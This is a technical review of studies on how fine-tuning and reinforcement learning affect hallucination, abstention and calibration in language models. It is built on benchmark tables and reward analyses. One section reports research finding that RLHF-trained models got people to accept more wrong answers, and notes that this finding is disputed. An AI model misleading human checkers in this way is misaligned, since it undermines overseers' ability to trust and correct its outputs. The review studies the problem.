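Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model is trained on facts it doesn't know. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions made from a database of facts, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions, and each time recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was true of 36% of the facts. Another 24% were "highly known", meaning that the most likely answer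 was always correct.

Gekhman and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. The model learned these much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best moment, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and answered other questions worse. A simple equation fits the results well:

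accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model has learned, and U is the share that are unknown facts it has learned. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns them all, they lower accuracy by about four percentage points. The readers who objected to Schulman's argument were partly right, since the model does eventually learn the new facts, but learning them makes it answer other questions less accurately.

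The damage was largest when all the training facts were unknown. The model's accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% after the best number of passes to 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on highly known facts stayed above 98%.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to generate answers without basing them on what it knows. As evidence, they found that the harm spread to kinds of questions missing from the training data. For example, training on where unfamiliar places are located could make answers about who founded a company less accurate. This spread fits Schulman's argument, but it also fits the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found, in which learning new facts disturbs the parameters that hold old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* mentions the related finding that after a model has learned a new fact,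 the words in the learned answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. A habit of guessing explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it is a weaker explanation for why the model gets a highly known fact wrong.

In another test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training questions with "I don't know". The table converts their results into shares of all test questions.

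| Label for unknown facts | Passes through the data | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Best number | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best number | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With the new labels, wrong answers fell by more than half, while correct answers fell by about seven percentage points. The experiment used no reinforcement learning. Once the researchers had sampled the model's answers to find out what it knew, imitation could teach it to abstain. Goldberg's claim that reinforcement learning is required is therefore too strong, though the training does need to take account of the model's own attempts.

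The study used only one model, because classifying the facts took more than 15 million answers. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't mix in other tasks, as developers do in practice, so it isn't clear whether multi-task training would reduce the harm.

### What a model does with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the guessing part of the argument more directly. Their idea is that a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning which responses usually go with them. The best response that ignores the question is

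P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar examples, L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the reference answer or reward for example i. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would give this "blind guess" whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

One experiment trained two copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In the first model's training set, the correct options for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. In the second's, they were half B and half C. Both models preferred the correct letter on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, while the second moved towards an even split between B and C.

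One experiment on TriviaQA compared three sets of training labels. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples abstained on unfamiliar questions instead. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen examples, and it abstained as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Including abstentions in the training data is therefore not enough unless they match the gaps in the model's knowledge.

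Reinforcement learning followed the same rule. Kang and colleagues trained models with two rewards that differed only in the score for abstaining:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| Reward B | +2 | −3 | 0 |

A correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one earns −3, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 5p − 3. Abstaining earns −3 under reward A and 0 under reward B. The model should therefore answer whenever p is above zero under reward A, but only when p is above 0.6 under reward B. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining under reward A but worse under reward B. Consistent with this, models trained with reward A guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, while those trained with reward B abstained.

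This experiment shows that Schulman's argument depends on the reward. A model that learns from its own attempts can still learn to guess if abstaining gets the same reward as a wrong answer. The right-or-wrong reward used to train many reasoning models has this flaw. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* criticises post-training more generally for penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

### When the reward model hallucinates

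For short questions, a program can compare the answer with a reference. Biographies and plot summaries are harder to check, so developers often use a reward model, which has gaps in its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also guess when scoring unfamiliar material. They gave it high scores if the unfamiliar examples in their training were all correct answers, and low scores if those examples were all wrong.

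A reward model's mistakenly high scores are expected to do more harm than its mistakenly low ones. A high score for an invented fact trains the language model to invent more facts, whereas a low score for a true fact only trains it to leave that fact out.

The cautious, or "conservative", reward model was trained on answers written by a model with the same knowledge, since both started from Llama 2 7B. Subjects unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the model that wrote the answers, so most answers about them contained errors and had low scores. A standard reward model, trained for comparison, used answers from GPT-3.5, which knows more. Those answers included many true statements that Llama couldn't verify, so Schulman's problem recurred in the reward model, which learned to trust unfamiliar claims.

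FActScore, an automatic fact checker, supplied the labels for both reward models, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The table shows the average share of true facts in the final models' answers.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

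The model trained with the conservative reward model stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones. It gave less detail on obscure subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The reinforcement-learning model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets, which correctly mentions the puppets but wrongly calls the show a series of films.

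The conservative reward model may have been more accurate as well as more cautious, which could also explain the result. It was trained on Llama's answers and then scored Llama's answers, while the standard one scored a style of writing it hadn't trained on. FActScore produced the training labels and also scored the final answers, so any errors in its labels would have counted in the models' favour.

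### What reinforcement learning from human feedback delivered

OpenAI's 2022 results for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, seemed to show that RLHF reduces hallucination. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers written by contractors and then applying RLHF. On "closed-domain" tasks, where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

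But GPT-3 had undergone neither supervised fine-tuning, which trains by imitation, nor reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't separate their effects. OpenAI also tested the model after supervised fine-tuning alone, and it hallucinated less than the models that went on to reinforcement learning. A commenter on Goldberg's post cited this as evidence against the whole argument. Another replied that the difference held only for the largest model, and that reinforcement learning had improved other things, such as following explicit instructions. Even so, the figures suggest that imitation produced the improvement over GPT-3 and that reinforcement learning undid part of it.

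This doesn't refute Schulman's argument, which applies to questions that a model answers from memory. Closed-domain tasks test faithfulness to a source the model is given, and Goldberg expected imitation to do well on such tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) has mixed evidence about memory. RLHF greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but damaged its calibration. On a set of MMLU questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points after pre-training to 7.4 points after post-training.

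The objective from the first section explains why this can happen. Suppose a group of questions each have two possible answers, and the model can tell only that answer A is right for 70% of them. Imitation loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, which is well calibrated. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, expected reward is highest when the model always chooses A. The KL penalty only partly limits this shift. The best balance between reward and penalty weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's expected reward. With β at 0.1, the odds on A rise from about 2.3 to 1 to about 127 to 1, so the model gives A a probability of about 99% although A is still right 70% of the time.

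This kind of overconfidence doesn't necessarily add false answers, since A was already the more likely choice. But it makes the model's probabilities harder to use for deciding when the model should abstain.

Human preferences are another problem. According to The Decoder, Schulman admitted that RLHF relied on what people found convincing, that raters often lacked the information to check a claim, and that the reward model predicted which answer was better but not by how much. In another talk that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, he described the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the goal and the result. Mitchell writes in his Stanford dissertation that annotators often prefer the more eloquent answer to the more factual one, so he developed training methods that use the model's own signals of correctness instead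 of human ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people limited time to check models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no more accurate, but the rate at which people accepted their wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the texts and 18.3% for the programs.

This finding is now in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on ICLR Blogposts, reports bugs in the experiment and argues that they are serious enough to threaten the conclusion, but it offers only partial evidence that fixing them would change the result. The original study therefore can't settle whether RLHF makes false answers more persuasive, though RLHF creates an incentive to do so whenever raters can't check what they read.

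### Does reinforcement learning add knowledge?

Schulman's argument assumes that a model learns facts in pre-training and that later training changes how it uses them. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models' factual knowledge by extending their pre-training before they had learned to follow instructions.

Liu and colleagues blame hallucination on the uneven frequency of facts. If brand A's red shoes appear in the training text 1,000 times more often than brand B's blue shoes, the model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. They collected the popular wrong answers that a model tended to give and trained it to prefer the correct answer over each one. They call this reinforcement learning, but the method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). They added the ordinary imitation loss on the correct answers because DPO alone can meet its objective by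 lowering the probability of the wrong answer without raising that of the right one.

Another measure was how often the correct answer appeared anywhere among the model's 50 most likely answers. This helps separate missing knowledge from knowledge the model has but doesn't use. The results below are for Qwen3-4B on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, and on a set of facts from Wikidata.

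| Added training | PopQA: first answer correct | PopQA: correct answer in top 50 | Wikidata: first answer correct | Wikidata: correct answer in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.05% | 31.60% | 20.65% | 66.96% |
| DPO only | 9.67% | 18.06% | 33.84% | 47.46% |
| Imitation only | 29.97% | 60.36% | 37.42% | 79.32% |
| Both | 37.69% | 66.39% | 46.20% | 78.98% |

On the Wikidata facts, DPO alone made the first answer correct more often, even though fewer lists contained the correct answer. It seems to have promoted answers the model already had. On PopQA, where the model had far fewer of the answers to begin with, DPO alone made both measures worse. Imitation nearly doubled the share of lists with the correct answer, and adding DPO mainly moved correct answers to the top.

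For Llama3-8B on PopQA, by contrast, either kind of training alone lowered accuracy, from 23.66% to 15.68% with DPO and 13.40% with imitation, but both together raised it to 50.16%. The correct answer was in the top 50 only slightly more often, up from 48.69% to 51.38%, so here, too, most of the improvement came from choosing better among answers the model could already produce.

Liu and colleagues trained the models on PopQA's own questions and answers, so these gains could come largely from memorisation, and they don't show that the models would make fewer errors about anything else. Even after both kinds of training, Qwen3-4B's first answer was not correct on 62% of PopQA questions. Its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.80% to 66.07%, although Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in overall performance.

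One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows why rewarding a model's own answers can't replace missing facts. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, the original model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³³. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make an answer more likely only if the model samples it, which in practice would never happen at that probability, so Liu and colleagues had to supply the answer. Without it, a reward could at most train the model to say that it doesn't know.

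## Did reinforcement learning for reasoning make models hallucinate more?

In April 2025, OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, that hallucinated more than an earlier one, o1. All three are reasoning models, which OpenAI trains with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before the final answer. The new models' system card, a report on their safety tests, gives results for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, a set of questions about people (OpenAI, 2025).

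| | PersonQA: correct | PersonQA: hallucinated | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 got more questions right than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It did not identify the underlying cause.

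The figures fit this explanation. OpenAI doesn't say what the hallucination rate is a percentage of, but no model's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to more than 100%, so both are probably percentages of all questions. If so, o1 left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. The share of questions answered was therefore 29 percentage points higher for o3, with correct answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17. The share of attempted answers that were wrong also rose, from about 25% to 36%, as one would expect if o1 had been skipping the harder questions.

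The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 was also trained with it. PersonQA is also an internal test, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of it. He doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

Experiments on smaller models have since shown that reinforcement learning can train a model to answer questions it should decline. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning also makes models worse at recalling facts. Some recent models hallucinate very little.

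### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Under a right-or-wrong reward, an answer with probability p of being correct scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing does better on average whenever p is above zero. In a 2025 post about the research by Kalai, Vempala and others, OpenAI illustrates this with birthdays. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses would score about 27 points and give more than 9,970 false answers, while a model that abstains would score 0.

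GRPO turns this difference into a change in behaviour. Suppose a model answers the same question eight times. It guesses seven times, once correctly, and says "I don't know" once. The correct guess has an advantage of about +2.65, while the six wrong guesses and the abstention each have about −0.38. The average over the seven guesses is +0.05, so training makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely. Questions on which every guess fails have no effect. Training therefore directly encourages guessing only on questions where guesses sometimes succeed, but the habit could spread to the others.

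Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about benchmarks. Most of the popular ones they examined give an abstention the same score as an error. Developers choose training data, architectures and algorithms partly by their benchmark scores, so they may end up favouring models that guess even if the reward used in training doesn't. The OpenAI post compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, using the company's own figures:

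| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false answers. Its two-point lead does not mean that it has more knowledge. GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two when Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rules to each question, which made clear when a guess would carry no penalty.

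The argument implies that models will abstain less, but not that they will lose facts they used to know. Studies of reasoning models often measure only one of these effects.

### Lost refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four small open models before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using a right-or-wrong reward. They asked the models unanswerable questions, including 600 word problems and 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located. A model passed only if its final answer was "I don't know".

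Every model refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the unanswerable word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%. Because the starting model was the same and the training was known, this is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can increase hallucination.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, which another model, o3-mini, had made by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The altered version no longer gives the first number, so the erased number can't be determined. It could be 37 if the numbers go from 27 to 44, or 7 if they go from 1 to 69. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training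 with the unanswerable problems, the model replied that it didn't know.

For an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" received a reward of 1 and any other response received 0. The reward still depended only on whether the response was correct, but abstaining was sometimes the correct response. The table compares ordinary training with training that included the 10%.

| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Correct on AMC 2023, a mathematics contest |
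|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The first three models recovered the ability to refuse, and refused much more often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had before any training. The smallest model needed far more unanswerable problems, and its refusals rose sharply only when these problems made up 30% of the data. This may be because it rarely answered "I don't know", so the reward had little to reinforce.

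AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, and accuracy fell less on most of the other mathematics tests. But the losses grew with the share of unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was about 45% when that share was 50%, compared with 55% when it was zero.

The reward may explain this. Suppose a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, and let p be its chance of solving a problem that does have an answer. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, abstaining gets an average reward of 0.1 and attempting an answer gets 0.9p, so abstaining is better when p is below about 11%. If half are unanswerable, abstaining is better unless p is 1. A model that could perfectly distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones would gain no reward by abstaining on the answerable ones.

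Shi and colleagues measured the 99% refusal rate only on factual questions that have no answers. A model that had learned to refuse everything outside mathematics would score just as well. At least on factual questions, the remedy may therefore have replaced hallucination with refusals to answer questions that do have answers.

### What the training pipeline changes

Before reinforcement learning, developers often use supervised fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning, a step called a cold start. Some skip this step and use reinforcement learning alone. Others skip reinforcement learning and train a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, which is called distillation. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared released models of all three types with their non-reasoning counterparts. The table gives accuracy for some of these pairs,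 with the non-reasoning model before the arrow.

| Reasoning model | Training for reasoning | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cold start and reinforcement learning | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Cold start and reinforcement learning | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
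| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Distillation only | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models with both stages became more accurate on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, and every distilled model's average accuracy fell. Developers who distill a smaller model do no reinforcement learning themselves, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of factual errors in reasoning models.

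Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline reduces hallucination, but their results show only that it raises accuracy. They didn't count abstentions, so a model that turned ten abstentions into four correct answers and six false ones would look better in their tables. Similarly, o3 abstained less than o1 on PersonQA and gave more correct answers and more false ones.

Low accuracy can also overstate how much a model hallucinates, because some errors by models trained only with reinforcement learning weren't false statements. When asked about a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, one of these models, DeepMath-Zero, repeated an invented quotation in its reasoning until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. This kind of repetition, which needs a different remedy from false statements, appeared in 15% to 18% of its wrong responses, compared with about 6% for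 GLM-4-Z1-32B. In another 4% to 5% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses, the final answer contradicted the reasoning.

The evidence on calibration is more relevant. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but widened by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B, a distilled model. They also report that the models' internal states lost information about uncertainty, but nine of their ten figures for this are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracy. This suggests a copying mistake, so the result is best set aside.

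They did not train any models. They compared Qwen3-32B with the same model with its reasoning switched off, which shows the effect of reasoning before answering, not of training. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, but R1 was developed from V3's base version, not from V3 itself. The models differ in too many other ways to establish that a cold start makes reinforcement learning safer, though it may well do so. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the effect of the full pipeline as debated.

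### Unsupported steps behind a correct answer

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek-R1. They used the misconception test TruthfulQA, a similar Chinese test called HalluQA, and a part of HaluEval in which a model picks the correct answer to a question from two options.

| | TruthfulQA: truthful | HaluEval: correct judgements | HalluQA: truthful |
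|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |

Li and Ng probably disagree with Yao and colleagues about the same two DeepSeek models because they used different tests. SimpleQA and TriviaQA require a model to recall a name or a date, and a long chain of thought gives it more chances to do so. But a long chain of thought also gives it more chances to make an error when a question invites a popular misconception or presents a plausible false answer. This isn't true of every reasoning model, since o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

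Li and Ng describe a dramatic increase in hallucination across six groups of models, but four of these groups consist of distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning of their own. Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right in only 11.6% of HaluEval cases, while random guessing between the two answers would be right in half. Ignorance alone can't explain such a low score, and many of the model's responses may have contained no usable judgement.

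Their account of the cause begins with 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had judged correctly and R1 had not. They traced most of R1's errors to incorrect steps in its reasoning, and they blame a reward that depends only on the final answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update for a sampled answer y is

g = R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where R(y) is the right-or-wrong reward and ∇ log π is the change to the parameters that would make y more likely. If the model is right with probability p, g is zero most of the time and large on rare occasions. Its variance is proportional to p(1 − p). Li and Ng describe this as extremely high when p is small, but p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. What grows is the variance relative to the square of the average update, which is (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.01 the ratio is 99, so the training signal is very noisy.

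They give two further reasons. To find the rare correct answers, the model has to keep its choices fairly random, which increases the risk that it will make something up. And if it always gives the same wrong answer, every reward is zero, so training doesn't move it towards a better one.

This analysis explains well why reinforcement learning may fail to correct a falsehood, but not why the model would produce more falsehoods, because an update of zero leaves the model unchanged. The point about randomness also conflicts with the experiment by Li, Zhou and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics made a model's choices less random. A more convincing cause is that the reasoning is not checked. When the final answer is correct, GRPO also makes any false statement in the reasoning more likely. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding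 only the final answer made unfaithful reasoning worse in small models.

Li and Ng's remedy, called FSPO, scores each sentence of the reasoning against a reference text. A sentence scores 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. The reward for the response is

R = R_answer + (1/N) Σⱼ R_factuality(zⱼ)

where R_answer is the right-or-wrong reward and z₁ to z_N are the sentences. FSPO then adjusts the advantage within the response. Suppose a response has an advantage of +1.5, but one of its sentences contradicts the text. The words in that sentence have an advantage of −1.5 instead, so training makes them less likely even though the response as a whole did well. In a response with a negative advantage, a supported sentence has its advantage made positive in the same way.

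They trained models on 2,000 questions that came with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems.

| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 48.0% | 39.5% | 35.7% |
| With FSPO | 58.4% | 83.0% | 52.0% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% | 36.7% | 12.2% | 33.1% |
| With FSPO | 41.1% | 67.1% | 42.0% | 68.3% |

Both models became more truthful and better at mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B improved without a cold start, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't necessarily make a model less factual, though the results of Yao and colleagues might suggest that it does. The models Yao and colleagues tested had trained mainly on formal problems such as mathematics, while FSPO added factual questions and checked the reasoning. The factual questions don't explain the whole gain, since ordinary GRPO on the same data did worse than FSPO on both HaluEval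 and MATH-500.

Nie and colleagues later applied both methods to a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on answering questions from a passage. FSPO increased the share of answers faithful to the passage from 66.2% to 69.5%. Ordinary GRPO increased it to 77.3%, but its answers matched the reference answers less closely than before training, while FSPO's matched them more closely. FSPO's advantage therefore depends on the model, the task and the measure.

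### What happens when a model reasons for longer

There is only weak evidence that switching off or shortening a model's reasoning reduces hallucination, as it should if long reasoning caused hallucination by itself. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' answers with a reference model of an artificial world. GPT-5.5's overall hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% whether its reasoning was off or set to low, medium or high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall rate was 7.2% without reasoning and 8.1% at the maximum setting. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

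*PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models respond to terms and entities that don't exist. The reasoning models it tested had higher hallucination rates than the non-reasoning ones. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether something existed, but much more likely to fail when the question assumed that it did, for example by asking for a date or a place. However, letting a model reason longer did not raise the rate. GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, although at medium and high it tended to run past the length limit.

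The difference between the models in *PhantomBench* could therefore come from how developers trained them rather than from how long they reasoned.

### Where released models stand

Released models' hallucination rates vary so much between tests that a single rate for a model means little. OpenAI reported a rate of around 1% for its GPT-5 models without web search on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test and found that GPT-5 had a rate of 64.8% with reasoning and 71.8% without.

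*HalluHard* has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more in the same conversation. Models must cite a source for every factual claim. For the first three subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims with a wrong citation or a source that doesn't support the claim, so a true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. For programming, it is the share of whole responses that use a nonexistent package or function, or make a similar error. The table averages the rates for the four subjects.

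| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% | – |

Reasoning reduced hallucination in the two OpenAI models and made almost no difference to DeepSeek's. Increasing the amount of reasoning didn't always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Web search had a larger effect, cutting Claude Opus 4.5's rate by about half, from 60.0% to 30.2%.

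In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often abstained when asked about made-up papers and artworks, but tended to guess about real ones that few people know. This fits the incentive to guess, because a guess about an obscure real paper is sometimes right. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more often and DeepSeek's model abstain less often, so reasoning doesn't push every model towards guessing.

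For newer models, the best comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the factual recall test by Jackson and colleagues. Its hallucination rate is still the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% on the original version. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. However, this change is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

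The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% right but had a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, which is about 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% rate together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% wrongly. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can't have been above 46, which means that Argon answered fewer than half the questions correctly. It gave very few false answers because it left so many questions without a full answer.

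None of these scores can show whether reinforcement learning increased or reduced hallucination, because developers change several things between one model and the next. One is size, and in *HalluHard* the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5, a larger difference than reasoning made to either OpenAI model. Newer models have also trained on different data, and some can search the web. Developers may teach a model to abstain through supervised examples, the reward or its instructions, and leaderboard scores don't show which method they used. A developer could measure the effect of reinforcement learning by testing its own model immediately before and after that stage, with search switched off, and reporting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

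## Can a reward teach a model to say it does not know?

A right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing because an abstention scores no more than an error. The simplest fix is to penalise errors. This has worked in small models, which gave far fewer wrong answers and kept most of their correct ones. But similar rewards have produced models that refused almost every question, and one that almost never refused.

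### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error earns −L. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when p − L(1 − p) is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. A penalty of zero gives the right-or-wrong reward, under which any chance of being right justifies an answer.

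Kalai and colleagues note that a designer can get the same threshold by scoring an error 0 and an abstention t = L/(1 + L). The two versions have the same effect under GRPO because one set of rewards is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, and the advantage formula removes both changes. For short questions, Wang, Yang and colleagues gave 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so their threshold was only 10%.

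### What GRPO does with an abstention

Suppose a model responds to the same question four times, with one correct answer, one abstention and two errors.

| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Reward with L = 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Error | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Error | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

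With the right-or-wrong reward, training makes both the abstention and the errors less likely. With the penalty, the group's mean reward is −0.25, so the abstention scores above average and training makes it more likely. If the group had two correct answers, one abstention and one error, the mean would be +0.25 and the abstention would have an advantage of −0.30, so training would make it less likely.

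An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative. With C correct answers and W wrong ones, this happens when C < L · W, which is the same as

C/(C + W) < L/(1 + L)

The left side is the share of the model's attempts that were correct. Each group therefore compares the model's success rate on that question with the threshold, so nobody has to find out beforehand what the model knows.

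This only works if the model sometimes abstains already, since a group of four wrong answers teaches it nothing about abstaining.

### What the penalty costs in correct answers

Suppose a model would answer 400 questions with 95% accuracy and another 600 with 10% accuracy. The table compares answering all 1,000 with abstaining on the 600.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with L = 0 | Score with L = 1 |
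|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 440 | 560 | 0 | 440 | −120 |
| Abstains on the 600 | 380 | 20 | 600 | 380 | 360 |

Abstaining prevents 540 false answers but also loses 60 correct ones. On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, the model's score would fall from 44% to 38%.

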